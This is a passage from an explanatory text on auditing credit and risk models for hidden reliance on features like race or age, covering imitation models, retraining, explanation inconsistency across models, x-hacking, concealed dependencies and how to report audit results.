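An auditor who can't even query the model can only study imitations of it, as Fisher and colleagues did with COMPAS. One imitation isn't enough to show that the model relies on a variable, because another might fit equally well without using it. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes this objection to the news organisation ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS depends on race. Even a class of imitations may give only a weak limit on the model's reliance. Fisher and colleagues' upper limit on how much shuffling race and sex increases error rose from 56 to 73 per cent when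 they allowed for sampling error.

### Why a retrained model needs a new audit

Banks retrain their models as new records come in. The new version may be just as accurate but rely on different features, so a finding about the old version may not apply to the new one.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studied five financial datasets, including several on credit risk. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks performed similarly, but explanations of their predictions for the same person were often inconsistent. Ordinary lending models might vary less, because the researchers left out weight decay and other techniques that could have made the networks more alike.

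Differences in explanations don't prove that models behave differently, but interventions have shown that models can. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes two networks that predicted kidney injury from hospital records and differed only in their random seed. In one comparison, altering the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the records changed 588 of the first network's decisions and 738 of the second's. Only 255 of these decisions changed in both networks.

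Changing the type of model can make a larger difference. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5. The scores agreed much more closely between two models of the same type than between, say, a tree-based model and a linear one. For one defendant, prior convictions had the largest SHAP score in a tree-based model, while age had the largest in a linear model.

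SHAP may still have been right. The models gave the same yes-or-no answers for the people in the data, but they could assign different probabilities or respond differently to other people, so an auditor should treat them as different models.

Someone who can choose among accurate models may also be tempted to pick one because its explanation looks good, a practice researchers call x-hacking. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska et al., 2026) tested two programs that train many models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. AutoGluon's best models mostly agreed on at least one important feature, while H2O's often didn't, so an H2O user has more explanations to choose from. Part of this difference may come from how the study measured importance, since it used weight-based importance for H2O's neural networks and permutation importance for most other models.

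For these reasons, the bank should commit to one model before the audit begins, and the auditor should record exactly which file was tested. When the bank retrains, the auditor can reuse the list of features, the sample and the editing software, but must rerun the test. Explanations may change more when training data is limited, according to research cited in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026).

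Some researchers prefer to report importance as a range over many good models, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) discusses for genetics. Like the averages over training runs described earlier, this range doesn't describe the one model a bank uses. Ley and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of several networks, which made explanations more consistent. A bank could deploy such an average, but would have to audit it as a new model, and averaging wouldn't remove a reliance on age that all the networks share.

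### Models altered to hide a dependence

People who control a model can alter it so that attribution scores conceal a reliance that still affects its outputs. An auditor should therefore treat attribution scores supplied by the bank as leads, not as evidence that a reliance is absent. For that evidence, the auditor should test how the deployed model responds to realistic matched pairs that the auditor chose and the bank didn't see in advance. The auditor also needs proof that the tested model is the one making decisions. One way to check is to resubmit past applications and compare the model's outputs with the bank's records.

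### Judging and reporting the result

A reader can often recognize a weak audit without repeating it:

| Warning sign | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No control models | Nobody knows how often the method is wrong | Results on models that do and don't use the feature |
| Only one training run | The result may be peculiar to that run | Several runs, each counted once |
| Only one method | Its blind spots become the audit's | A method of another kind, and an intervention |
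| Scores without error bars | Differences may be due to chance | Confidence intervals and unedited reruns |
| A clean result from a method never shown able to find the fault | The test may be blind or broken | A planted effect that the same test detects |

The last sign is the easiest to overlook, because a test that checks the wrong place can produce the same numbers as one that finds no problem. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found this in its own software for checking benchmarks. Six of the seven faults were in older code, but the seventh appeared while the researchers were fixing another, so the controls are worth rerunning after every change to the software.

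Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution scores. It covers the model and the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, the sampling, the method's mathematical guarantees, the approximation error, a randomization check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. Their example for a credit-risk model with 14 columns fits in a paragraph and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect.

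The checklist would let another researcher reproduce the scores, but an audit report also needs the error rates on the controls and the smallest effect the test could detect. For the lending model, an auditor with a clean finding could report that in 3,000 recent applications, no change of age within the tested range moved the score by 0.2 points or more. The auditor would add that the same test detected a planted effect of that size in 19 of 20 control models and raised no alarm on 20 clean ones, and that the finding applies only to the model file named in the report.
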